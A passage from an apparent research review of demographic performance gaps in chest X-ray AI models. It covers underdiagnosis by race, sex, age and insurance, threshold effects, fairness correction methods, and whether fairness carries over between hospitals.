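| NIH | 43.5% | 0.006 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 47.8% | 0.002 |
| PadChest | about 50% | about 0 |

The score is a variant of the AUROC that combines the sensitivity for all patients with the false positive rate for one group. The ordinary AUROC within each group did not improve as the group's share of the training data rose. Under-representation therefore harmed a group mainly by causing more false positives when the same threshold was used for all patients.

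Anomaly detectors may respond differently from models trained on disease labels, but the other experiments also point to a small effect. Alloula and colleagues' steepest slope for any group in their real datasets was 0.14. At CheXpert's 41% share of women, that slope would mean a loss of 0.013 in accuracy compared with a 50% share. In Larrazabal and colleagues' experiment, if the loss shrinks steadily as the share of women rises from 25% to 50%, the loss at 41% should be about a third of the loss at 25%.

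Other causes can contribute much more than under-representation to the performance gap between men and women. With equal numbers of men and women in training, Meissen and colleagues' detectors still scored 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women on NIH. That 0.11 gap is nearly 20 times the estimated loss from NIH's shortage of women.

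## Do models make more errors for some patients, and where do the gaps come from?

Chest X-ray models miss more disease in some groups of patients and raise more false alarms in others. Much of the gap between racial groups seems to arise because researchers apply one decision threshold to groups whose scores are higher or lower overall. The largest comparison so far found no clear racial difference within a single hospital in how well models rank images by likelihood of disease. However, models also rank images better at some ages than at others.

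### The studies that began the debate

Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *CheXclusion*, trained DenseNet-121 networks on NIH, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and all three pooled. For each finding, they chose the threshold with the best F1 score and used it for every patient. They then took the difference in sensitivity between the best-served and worst-served group, and averaged it over the findings:

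| Mean gap in sensitivity | NIH | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | All three pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.072 | 0.045 |
| Age | 0.413 | 0.270 | 0.245 | 0.215 |
| Race | – | – | 0.226 | – |
| Insurance | – | – | 0.100 | – |

Averaged across findings in MIMIC-CXR, the model caught about 23 more of every 100 cases in the best-served racial group than in the worst-served one. Its detection rate for Hispanic patients was below the median across racial groups for 9 of 13 findings, and its rate for patients with Medicaid was lower for 10 of 13. It caught a smaller share of cases in women than in men for 10 of 13 findings in MIMIC-CXR, but for only 7 of 13 in CheXpert, about what chance would produce.

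The pooled model had the smallest gaps, but the comparison is too uneven to show that combining sources reduces bias, as the team suggested it might. The pooled average covers only the eight labels that the datasets share, while the NIH average includes rare ones such as emphysema, where the age gap was 1.00, meaning the model found every case in one age group and none in another. At least one of those groups probably had very few cases. The pooled test set is also larger, which shrinks the gap between the best and worst groups even if the model is no fairer. A better test would compare the pooled model with each local model on the same images and labels.

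A year later, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with a finding whom the model labels healthy. They calculated it as the false positive rate for the "No Finding" label, again with one threshold for all patients. In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and those with Medicaid. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women.

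Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and in the pooled data, although *Supplementary Materials for Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis* describes the difference between the sexes in CheXpert as slight. In NIH, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, but that test set had very few images of the oldest patients.

The groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis: the model less often called their healthy members ill. The team argued that random errors would raise both rates, so the model must be selectively calling these patients healthy. This argument rules out random error, but it doesn't show that the model is worse at recognising disease in these groups. The same pattern would appear if the threshold for calling a patient ill were too high for one group and too low for another.

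Whether a group looks disadvantaged also depends on the question. Here is an invented example with 1,000 young and 1,000 old patients:

| | Young | Old |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with a finding | 200 | 800 |
| Of these, called healthy | 60 (30%) | 80 (10%) |
| Patients without a finding | 800 | 200 |
| Of these, called healthy | 720 | 120 |
| "Healthy" results that are wrong | 60 of 780 (8%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

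Disease is three times as likely to be missed in young patients as in older ones, yet a "healthy" result is far more reliable when the patient is young. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this reversal in their own data, where "healthy" results were more reliable for women than for men and for younger people than for older ones.

### The objection: different diseases and different labels

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the experiment couldn't separate a biased model from biased data. They first pointed to differences between the patients. In CheXpert, 7% of White, 9% of Asian and 9% of Black women over 40 are labelled "No Finding", compared with 15% of White, 14% of Asian and 21% of Black women under 40. When groups differ this much, a single threshold will give them different error rates.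 Developers can correct for such differences by reweighting the data or adjusting thresholds if the same appearance means the same disease in every group.

Their second point concerned the labels. If doctors miss disease more often in one group, the dataset records some of its sick patients as healthy, and no reweighting can repair that. Bernhardt and colleagues add that the test set then has the same errors as the training set, so a comparison of error rates can mislead in both directions. Suppose 100 people in a group are ill, but the labels record only 80 of them as ill:

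| | Model that finds 90% of all disease | Model that has learned the doctors' errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed, of the 80 labeled ill | 8 | 8 |
| Missed, of the 20 labeled healthy | 2 | 20 |
| Measured underdiagnosis rate | 10% | 10% |
| True underdiagnosis rate | 10% | 28% |

The two models look equally good at finding disease. The better one looks worse overall because it correctly finds 18 more patients with disease, and the test counts them as false alarms.

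The "No Finding" labels that Zhang and colleagues checked were least accurate for the oldest patients, so label quality differs by age. This doesn't show that label quality also differs by race. Errors by the labeling software are a separate problem from diagnoses that doctors missed.

Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) raised a related objection in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, arguing that researchers must account for other differences between groups before attributing a gap to race or sex. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues answered both letters in a joint reply in *Nature Medicine* the same year. They had already argued in their original paper that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even if a disease is rarer in one group, because missed diagnoses still harm the people in that group who are ill. They had also acknowledged that the labels might contain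 doctors' biases, and warned that a model could miss further diagnoses on top of those the doctors had missed.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A higher miss rate can harm patients whatever its cause, but what would help depends on the cause, which the 2021 experiment doesn't identify.

### Worse ranking or a badly placed threshold?

A model can miss more disease in one group for two reasons. It may be worse at telling the group's sick patients from its healthy ones, which lowers the AUROC within the group. Or it may tell them apart just as well but give the whole group lower scores, so fewer sick patients reach the threshold used for all groups.

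In this invented example, scores follow bell curves of equal width. Group B's scores are distributed like group A's, but shifted down by a fixed amount. In group C, only images with the finding have lower scores than in group A.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC within the group | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity at the shared threshold | 79% | 62% | 62% |
| False positive rate at the shared threshold | 12% | 4% | 12% |
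| Sensitivity with a lower threshold for this group | – | 79% | 79% |
| False positive rate with that lower threshold | – | 12% | 24% |

The model misses the same share of cases in groups B and C, so comparing sensitivity alone can't show that the two groups need different fixes. Lowering the decision threshold for B gives it the same error rates as group A. In C, a lower threshold finds the missed cases only by doubling the false alarms, so that group needs a better model.

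Lower scores for a group aren't necessarily a mistake. In the MIMIC-CXR sample used by Glocker and colleagues, 27% of images from White patients and 16% of those from Black patients are labeled with effusion. If effusions look alike in both groups, an image with a 50% probability of effusion at the 27% rate should have a 34% probability at the 16% rate, after correcting the odds for prevalence. A model that picks up this difference, through age or other cues, could give accurate probabilities and still miss more effusions in Black patients. Whether to accept the additional misses or lower the threshold depends on the harm of a missed effusion compared with a false alarm, which the AUROC doesn't measure.

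### Making the test groups alike

Glocker and colleagues tested how much of the racial gap comes from differences between the patients. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and set each threshold to give a false positive rate of 20% over all patients. They then drew new test sets from the same images, with equal numbers from each racial group and similar ages and disease prevalence. Each cell shows the rate before and after this resampling:

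| | White | Asian | Black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CheXpert: underdiagnosis rate | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% | 23% → 20% |
| MIMIC-CXR: underdiagnosis rate | 19% → 20% | 17% → 19% | 25% → 21% |
| CheXpert: sensitivity for effusion | 77% → 78% | 78% → 80% | 71% → 72% |
| CheXpert: false positive rate for effusion | 21% → 21% | 19% → 21% | 16% → 18% |
| MIMIC-CXR: sensitivity for effusion | 84% → 85% | 84% → 82% | 79% → 80% |
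| MIMIC-CXR: false positive rate for effusion | 22% → 22% | 20% → 22% | 15% → 16% |

The underdiagnosis gap disappeared in CheXpert and shrank from eight percentage points to two in MIMIC-CXR. This result is the strongest support for Bernhardt and colleagues' objection because it concerns the same label and two of the same datasets as the 2021 study.

Resampling changes the underdiagnosis rate, which counts only patients who have a finding, probably because the types of findings differ between racial groups. Among MIMIC-CXR images with any finding, about 38% of those from White patients show an effusion, compared with 26% of those from Black patients. Effusions are relatively easy to detect. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the patients their model missed had effusions less often, and lung lesions more often, than sick patients in general. A group with fewer effusions and more findings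 that are hard to see will have a higher underdiagnosis rate even if the model treats every image alike. Differences in age and in the type and size of the abnormality also account for part of the racial gap in other comparisons.

Resampling changed little for effusion. Glocker and colleagues concluded that the models are worse at detecting effusion in Black patients. The CheXpert results support this, with AUROCs on the resampled set of 0.85 for Black patients, 0.87 for White patients and 0.88 for Asian patients. In MIMIC-CXR, however, the AUROC was slightly higher for Black patients (0.90) than for White patients (0.89). The models detected fewer effusions in Black patients there, but also raised fewer false alarms, as with group B in the invented example.

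Glocker and colleagues also tested the model trained on CheXpert on MIMIC-CXR, and vice versa. The gaps barely changed, and the underdiagnosis rate for Black patients in MIMIC-CXR was 25% with either model. They took this as a sign that the gaps come from the test patients and not from what a model learned in training. But in both datasets, Black patients have fewer effusions and more clear X-rays than White patients. A model trained on either dataset could learn to give Black patients lower scores for effusion, so the swap can't rule out an effect of training.

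### Moving the threshold

If groups differ in how often they have bedside X-rays, using a separate threshold for each view could narrow the gap without recording patients' race. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lotter reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis this way in 2024.

Suppose, for example, that a model uses one threshold for all images and misses 10% of sick patients on AP views and 30% on PA views. It would miss 18% of sick patients in a group with 60% AP images, and 22% in a group with 40%. If each view had its own threshold, chosen so that the model misses 20% of sick patients on both, the two groups would have the same miss rate.

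Setting a separate threshold for each racial group would address the gap more directly, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list several problems. A hospital would need to know each patient's race, which people may report differently at different times. Covering combinations such as Black women with Medicaid would require far more thresholds, each estimated from few patients. And if one group's curve of sensitivity against false positive rate lies entirely below another's, no pair of thresholds can equalize both error rates unless the hospital deliberately worsens the results for the better-served group.

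Lowering a shared threshold is simpler, but it doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied 13 rare findings in MIMIC-CXR. They kept the model's scores but used lower thresholds than the ones that gave the best F1 scores. They chose these lower thresholds to find more cases in the worst-served group while keeping at least 5% of positive calls correct.

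| | Thresholds with the best F1 | Lower thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare findings missed, all patients | 86.6% | 74.1% |
| Missed in the worst-served sex | 91.2% | 79.5% |
| Missed in the worst-served age group | 98.3% | 87.3% |
| Missed in the worst-served racial group | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Missed in the worst-served insurance group | 90.2% | 81.9% |
| Positive calls for rare findings per 100 studies | 6.4 | 19.3 |

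With the lower thresholds, the model missed fewer cases in every row but made three times as many positive calls. The gap between the worst-served racial group and all patients grew from about 8 to 14 percentage points because other patients gained more. The model still missed most rare findings. It ranks these findings poorly, and no threshold can fully make up for that.

### 117 models at two hospitals

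Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues and Glocker and colleagues each tested one or two kinds of network. Lotfinia and colleagues asked whether the difference between ranking and thresholds holds across more networks. They used nine public encoders, three trained on medical images and six on general ones. For each encoder, they fitted a simple classifier to its frozen features for each of 13 findings, giving 117 models. Each model used one threshold for all patients and hospitals, set to give 80% sensitivity on validation images.

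The table compares the racial groups within each hospital. A gap is the difference between the groups with the highest and the lowest value.

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models with a significant gap in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median gap in AUROC | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median AUROC gap expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Models with a significant gap in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
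| Median gap in false positive rate | 0.118 | 0.059 |
| Median false positive gap expected by chance | 0.038 | 0.029 |

For the median model in Boston, the racial group with the highest false alarm rate had 12 more false alarms per 100 images without the finding than the group with the lowest. At Stanford, the difference was 6. Differences in view and age explain only part of this gap. The average gap in false positive rate was significant in 114 models when the team compared patients from the same hospital, in 102 when the patients also had the same view, and in 88 when they were also in the same age band. This suggests that setting a separate threshold for each view would leave many gaps in place, although Lotter studied underdiagnosis and these 13 findings don't include "No Finding".

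Fewer false alarms didn't mean better care. In MIMIC-CXR, the group with the fewest false alarms was also the one with the most missed cases in 60 of the 117 models, about twice as many as expected by chance. Hispanic patients most often had both. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the median results were:

| | Hispanic | White |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 13% | 28% |

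At Stanford, Black patients most often had the lowest values of both rates. But the same group had the lowest values of both in 48 models, compared with 39 expected by chance, so the evidence for a pure threshold effect is weaker than in Boston.

The contrast between zero models and 107 also overstates the difference between ranking and thresholds. Most findings are uncommon, so a false positive rate is calculated from many images, while an AUROC also depends on the few images that show the finding. This makes it harder for a gap in AUROC to reach significance. Sensitivity also showed no significant racial gap in either hospital, even though a threshold effect should produce one.

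Lotfinia and colleagues measured this weakness. They shuffled patients' recorded race so that no real gap existed, then added noise to the smallest group's scores to make its ranking worse. The test detected a median AUROC gap of 0.042 only 25% of the time, and a gap of 0.078 64% of the time. A gap of 0.04 would matter, since models in the 2019 grid by Pooch and colleagues lost less than twice that on average when moved to another hospital. The study makes large racial differences in ranking unlikely for these models, but it can't rule out modest ones.

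### Gaps that come from the hospital or from counting

Pooling patients from the two hospitals produced gaps in ranking that neither hospital had alone. Over all test patients, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial gap in AUROC. All of the Hispanic test patients and three quarters of the Black ones come from MIMIC-CXR, collected in Boston, while about three quarters of the Asian ones come from CheXpert, collected at Stanford. Comparing racial groups in the pooled data therefore partly compares the two hospitals.

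One pneumothorax model raised false alarms on 34% of images from Asian patients and 11% of those from Hispanic patients. Pneumothorax labels are about two and a half times as common in CheXpert, which comes from Stanford, as in MIMIC-CXR, and Stanford's sicker patients have more tubes and drains that could trigger a false alarm. So some of the apparent racial gap is probably a difference between hospitals.

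Counting images as if each came from a different person can also create false gaps. Someone with 30 bedside X-rays may have an old scar that triggers the same false alarm in all of them. A statistical test based on images would count these as 30 separate pieces of evidence about the patient's group.

To measure the effect, Lotfinia and colleagues again shuffled race among the patients, so that any gap was due to chance. A sound test should call about 5% of such gaps significant:

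| Share of chance gaps called significant | Counting images | Resampling patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 13% | 6% |
| Sensitivity | 21% | 7% |
| False positive rate | 52% | 5% |

About half of the gaps in false positive rate looked real but weren't. This casts doubt on the narrow confidence intervals in earlier studies that ignored repeated patients, but it doesn't overturn those studies as a whole. In a reanalysis of published results that allowed for repeated images, 16 of 21 gaps in error rates from chest X-ray studies remained significant.

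### Does the encoder cause the gaps?

Lotfinia and colleagues then trained 22 encoders of their own on MIMIC-CXR. They trained some on the hospital's natural mix of patients and others on an equal number of images from each of five racial categories. For some, they removed sex, race and age from the reports, and for others they added these details. They also included an untrained encoder with random weights. In all, they built another 299 models from these encoders.

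| Encoder | Models with a significant racial gap in false positive rate | Median gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural mix of patients | 146 of 156 | 0.089 |
| Racially balanced images | 75 of 78 | 0.096 |
| Reports without demographic terms | 25 of 26 | 0.092 |
| Reports with demographic details added | 26 of 26 | 0.102 |
| Random weights | 13 of 13 | 0.093 |

None of the 299 models had a significant racial gap in AUROC within either hospital. An untrained encoder gave the same gap as a trained one, so the encoder's training probably didn't cause it.

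Race-balanced pretraining didn't help, but this is little evidence about whether balancing the data for the diagnostic task would help. The team balanced only the images used to train the encoder and fitted the final classifiers to the usual, unbalanced mix of patients. Those classifiers could have learned any difference in prevalence between groups. The team also didn't fine-tune whole networks, which might behave differently, or test whether new thresholds would remove the gaps.

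Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, found that encoder features that contain more information about race don't necessarily produce larger gaps. They kept the encoder RAD-DINO frozen, built classifiers on different layers of it, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR images resampled to balance the groups while preserving prevalence. Race was hardest to predict from the early layers, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.95 for the late layers. Yet classifiers built on the early layers had some of the largest gaps in diagnostic AUROC.

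This fits the earlier evidence that recognising a characteristic is different from using it. But the comparison covers only one encoder and one hospital, and it doesn't show how many of the gaps are larger than chance would produce.

### Age, sex and insurance

Age affects how well models rank patients with a finding above those without it, as well as their error rates. Within hospitals, Lotfinia and colleagues found a significant age gap in AUROC in 64 of the 117 models and in false positive rate in 116. Because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, changing thresholds alone can't remove the difference. Older patients often have several findings at once, which may make each one harder to recognise. Less accurate labels for older people could also lower their measured AUROC, even if the model read their images correctly.

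The gaps by sex resemble those by race. AUROC didn't differ significantly between men and women in any model on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert or NIH, but it did in 8 of 54 models on PadChest. Seven of those eight detected cardiomegaly, and their AUROC was 0.023 to 0.036 higher for women. False positive rates differed significantly by sex in 93 models on MIMIC-CXR, 55 on CheXpert and 46 on PadChest, but in none on NIH.

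Age differences explained most of the gaps between insurance groups. Patients aged 60 or over account for 81% of images from people with Medicare, compared with 28% for Medicaid and 32% for private insurance. Within hospitals, 59 models had a significant AUROC gap between insurance groups, but none did among patients in the same age band. The number of models with a significant gap in false positive rate fell from 116 to 18 in the same comparison.

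Age differences don't fully explain the higher underdiagnosis rate that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported for Medicaid patients in 2021. They left out the Medicare group, and patients with Medicaid and private insurance are of similar age. Splitting patients into age bands also makes each group smaller, so real gaps are harder to detect.

### Vision-language models

Newer models can learn from X-rays and their written reports without any disease labels, which might avoid some of the bias in the labels. Yang, Liu and colleagues tested one such model, CheXzero, on five datasets (*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, 2025). CheXzero diagnoses a disease by checking whether an image matches a sentence such as "The patient has pneumonia" better than its opposite.

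In MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero had higher underdiagnosis rates for women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients, much as the DenseNets had in 2021. The rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. On physician-labeled PadChest images, the gap between men and women exceeded 5 points for 31 of 48 findings, and the gap between the youngest and oldest adults exceeded 20 points for 45.

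Some of these figures must be based on very few patients. The age gap for tracheostomy tubes (breathing tubes in the neck) was 100 points, meaning the model found every tube in one age group and missed every one in the other. Only 163 images across all ages showed such a tube.

Most of the evidence suggests that the gaps in error rates are a threshold effect. Yang and colleagues applied the same threshold to every group when they tested CheXzero, and groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis. Disease prevalence also differed significantly between the groups. Reporting the AUROC within each group would show whether CheXzero is also worse at ranking images with disease above images without it in some groups. The results of Lotfinia and colleagues make this seem likely for age, but the published gaps in error rates can't show it.

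Yang and colleagues also report that CheXzero had larger gaps between patient groups than three radiologists did on 666 CheXpert test images, although its overall accuracy was similar or better. For an enlarged outline of the heart and central chest, they give a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for race. So few images can hardly support such certainty. If the test set has the same racial mix as the full dataset, only about 36 of its images are of Black patients, and fewer of those show the finding. The p-value probably comes from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same images, which can make almost any difference look certain.

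The comparison also depends on where the model's threshold lies. A different threshold would change its gaps, while each radiologist's answers stay fixed.

Learning from reports doesn't seem to be the main source of the gaps. On MIMIC-CXR test images, CheXzero, which learns from reports, had smaller gaps than a DenseNet trained on disease labels, but the DenseNet generally had smaller gaps on the other four datasets.

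## Does a model made fair at one hospital stay fair at another?

A model made fair at one hospital does not reliably stay fair at another. Researchers can narrow differences in error rates between patient groups at the hospital where they train a model. But in the largest study of whether this carries over to other hospitals, a smaller gap at the training hospital was clearly associated with a smaller gap elsewhere for only half of the combinations of finding and patient group. Some newer methods have narrowed gaps on a second dataset, though most of those tests only trained a model on data from Boston or Stanford and tested it on data from the other.

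### What counts as fair

Fairness has several definitions, and a model usually can't satisfy all of them. In the table, Y is the label, S is the model's score, G is the patient's group, and Ŷ is 1 if S reaches the decision threshold and 0 otherwise.

| Criterion | Formula, for any two groups a and b | What it makes equal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | P(Ŷ = 1 \| G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 \| G = b) | The share of images called positive |
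| Equalized odds | P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and y = 1 | Sensitivity and false positive rate |
| Predictive parity | P(Y = 1 \| Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 \| Ŷ = 1, G = b) | The share of positive calls that are right |
| Calibration by group | P(Y = 1 \| S = p, G = a) = p, for every score p and every group | The meaning of a score |
| Minimax fairness | Choose the model with the smallest value of max over g of error(g) | Nothing, but the worst-served group does as well as possible |

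Equalized odds and calibration conflict when a finding is more common in one group. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, report that effusion is labeled in 24.0% of MIMIC-CXR images from White patients and 13.4% of those from Black patients. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups:

| Per 1,000 images | White patients | Black patients |
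| --- | --- | --- |
| Images with an effusion | 240 | 134 |
| Correct positive calls | 192 | 107 |
| False positive calls | 76 | 87 |
| Positive calls that are right | 72% | 55% |
| Negative calls that are wrong | 7% | 3% |

This model satisfies equalized odds, but if it gives the same score to every image it flags as positive, that score is miscalibrated for at least one group. Scores of 0.72 for White patients and 0.55 for Black patients would restore calibration. At a threshold of 0.60, however, the model would then detect 80% of the effusions in White patients and none in Black patients.

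If prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect model can't be calibrated in every group and also have average scores that match across groups, both among sick patients and among healthy ones. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, note that the conflict is weaker for yes-or-no predictions, because error rates can still match at a particular threshold. In the example, they match at 0.50.

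### How researchers correct a model

The simplest correction is to use images from small groups more often in training, or to penalize errors on those images more. MIMIC-CXR has about four times as many images from White patients as from Black patients, so balancing the two groups would mean using each image from a Black patient about four times as often.

GroupDRO instead concentrates on whichever group the model currently handles worst. Each group has a weight in the training penalty, and the method updates it after every batch of images:

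new weight ∝ old weight × exp(η × group's average penalty)

The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. If η is 1, two groups that start with weights of 0.5 each and have average penalties of 0.5 and 0.3 end up with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

Adversarial training tries to remove demographic information from the image features. A second network learns to predict the patient's group from the features, while the encoder learns to detect disease and make the second network fail:

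encoder's penalty = disease penalty − α × second network's penalty

In DANN, a common version, the encoder removes information about the group across all images. CDANN removes it separately among images with the finding and images without it. Parikh and colleagues show that perfect removal forces demographic parity in DANN and gives equalized odds in CDANN.

When prevalence differs between two groups, a model that satisfies demographic parity must have error rates in the two groups that add up to at least the difference in prevalence. In MIMIC-CXR, 64.0% of images from people aged 18 to 40 have the "No Finding" label, compared with 23.3% from people aged 80 or over. Any model that gave this label to equal shares of both groups would have error rates adding up to at least 40.7 percentage points.

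A hospital can also leave the model unchanged and set a separate threshold for each group, such as the one that gives 80% sensitivity in that group.

### Closing a gap by making every group worse

Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary training with nine alternatives on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They trained separate models for "No Finding", pneumothorax and fracture, and tested each model on held-out images from the dataset it was trained on. No method improved results for the worst-served group more than simply balancing the groups did.

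Three of the methods added a penalty for differences between the groups' scores. As Zhang and colleagues increased this penalty for "No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR, the racial gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate shrank to zero, but AUROC fell substantially in every group and calibration worsened. Whenever sensitivity rose in a group, specificity fell.

This can happen because making scores less informative is an easy way to equalize error rates across groups. A model that gives every patient the same score satisfies equalized odds but can't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that developers should first ask why a gap exists, because not every gap needs correcting.

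The results also depend on how researchers choose the final model. When Zhang and colleagues chose the settings with the best AUROC for the worst-served group, they got weak penalties that did not close the gaps between groups.

### 3,456 models and five outside datasets

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether fairness carries over to other hospitals. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR to detect "No Finding", effusion, pneumothorax and cardiomegaly. For each finding, they tried to reduce gaps between groups defined by age, sex, race, or sex and race together. They used six training methods, including ordinary training, resampling, GroupDRO, DANN and CDANN, with 12 settings per method and three random starts per setting, for a total of 3,456 models.

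Each gap was the difference in missed cases between two groups, such as people aged 18 to 40 and people aged 80 or over. For "No Finding", it was the difference in underdiagnosis rate.

The corrections often worked within MIMIC-CXR. Ordinary models for cardiomegaly had an age gap of about 20 percentage points, and some GroupDRO and DANN models closed it with a similar AUROC. This looks more encouraging than Zhang and colleagues' result, but some models got worse in ways AUROC doesn't measure. "No Finding" models with smaller gaps in underdiagnosis tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups (correlations from −0.45 to −0.85), as well as lower average precision and F1 scores. With 216 models for each combination of finding and patient characteristic, the best trade-off may also be partly due to chance.

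The team then tested the models on five other datasets. A model's AUROC on MIMIC-CXR was a good guide to its AUROC elsewhere, but its fairness gap on MIMIC-CXR did not reliably predict its gap elsewhere. Across the 16 combinations, the correlation between the two gaps was negative in five and positive but below 0.5 in another three. It ranged from 0.98 for effusion by age to −0.50 for pneumothorax by sex and race. In the pneumothorax case, choosing the model that looked fairest on MIMIC-CXR would tend to give other hospitals a less fair one.

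Part of this inconsistency may come from the test data. Yang and colleagues merged the outside datasets into one by default. By their counts, NIH supplies about 39% of its images of people aged 18 to 40, but only about 1% of those aged 80 or over. An age gap measured on the merged set is therefore partly a difference between NIH and the other hospitals.

### Why a fair model can become unfair

A gap changes when the move affects one group more than another. Yang and colleagues write this as:

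new gap between a and b = old gap + change in a's error rate − change in b's error rate

For example, the underdiagnosis rate of a "No Finding" model trained on CheXpert differed by only 0.1 percentage points between women and men at Stanford. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which left the rate for women 3.2 points higher than the rate for men.

The patients also differ between the two hospitals. At Stanford, the "No Finding" label is almost equally common in women (10.2%) and men (9.9%), but in Boston it is more common in women (42.6%) than in men (37.2%). If the female patients in Boston are healthier on average, those who are ill may also have milder disease, and their X-rays would be easier to mistake for clear ones.

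Calibration can fail across age groups for the same reason. Effusion is more common at Stanford than in Boston at every age, but the relative difference is greatest in young adults, whose images are more than three times as likely to have the label at Stanford. The table is for an image whose appearance triples the odds of an effusion in both age groups and at both hospitals. The last row applies the odds correction for the change in overall prevalence, from 20.0% of all images in MIMIC-CXR to 38.6% in CheXpert.

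| | Aged 18–40 | Aged 80 or over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence of effusion in MIMIC-CXR | 8.1% | 31.0% |
| Prevalence of effusion in CheXpert | 27.0% | 44.2% |
| Right probability for this image in Boston | 21% | 57% |
| Right probability for this image at Stanford | 53% | 70% |
| Boston probability after one correction for everyone | 40% | 77% |

Even after the correction, a model calibrated for both age groups in Boston would therefore give probabilities at Stanford that are too low for young adults and too high for the oldest patients. At a threshold of 50%, it would miss this young adult's likely effusion.

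Parikh and colleagues prove that if image features match across patient groups within each label, they still match after a pure prior shift, in which only the groups' disease rates change. If the features match only across all images, that match is lost. A prior shift also leaves each group's false positive and false negative rates unchanged at a fixed threshold, so when these rates change, something else must differ, such as disease severity or the labels.

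Here is an invented example with severity. A model finds 90% of large effusions and 60% of small ones, whatever the patient's age:

| | Young: share of effusions that are large | Old: share of effusions that are large | Missed in young patients | Missed in old patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boston | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Stanford | 80% | 50% | 16% | 25% |

The model processes every image the same way at both hospitals, but a nine-point gap appears because young patients at Stanford are sicker. No one could have corrected for this in advance using only Boston's images.

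Yang and colleagues also found that prevalence only partly explained the gaps within MIMIC-CXR. When they balanced the test images by age, race and prevalence, some gaps shrank, but significant ones remained. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) similarly found from two medical applications that real shifts can be more complex than researchers often assume, and that whether a correction works depends strongly on what has changed.

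### Which models stayed fairest

A developer often has to choose a model without seeing data from the hospital that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making that choice from MIMIC-CXR data alone. They first excluded models with a much lower AUROC than the best ordinary model. For each model a rule chose, they then measured how much its fairness gap outside MIMIC-CXR exceeded that of the fairest available model.

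Models whose features revealed the least about the patient's group had smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals, on average, than models chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, domain-adversarial training (DANN) did best.

The study reports p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷ for these comparisons, but they probably come from comparing 1,000 resamples of the same results. The averages cover 42 tests, which the available data suggest were divided as follows:

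| Outside dataset | Images | Groups compared | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CheXpert | 222,792 | Age, sex, race, sex with race | 16 |
| PadChest | 144,478 | Age, sex | 8 |
| NIH | 112,120 | Age, sex | 8 |
| SIIM (pneumothorax only) | 11,582 | Age, sex | 2 |
| VinDr-CXR | 6,354 | Age, sex | 8 |

Some of these tests must use very few cases. VinDr-CXR has about 320 images of people aged 80 or over. If pneumothorax is as common in this group as in the whole dataset, only about two of those images show it.

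Parikh and colleagues disagree that developers should aim to remove demographic information. They argue that earlier methods may have helped because they removed only some of it, which discouraged the model from relying on unnecessary cues. In their own experiments on CheXpert, they deleted half of the positive images of women to create a difference in prevalence, then tried to remove information about sex:

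| Edema model | AUROC | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Sex removed across all images | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Sex removed within each label | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Removing information about sex from the features within each label reduced the gap in error rates most, but both methods made the predicted probabilities less accurate for one sex than for the other. Neither method removed all of this information, since other networks could still predict sex from the features with an AUROC of about 0.6.

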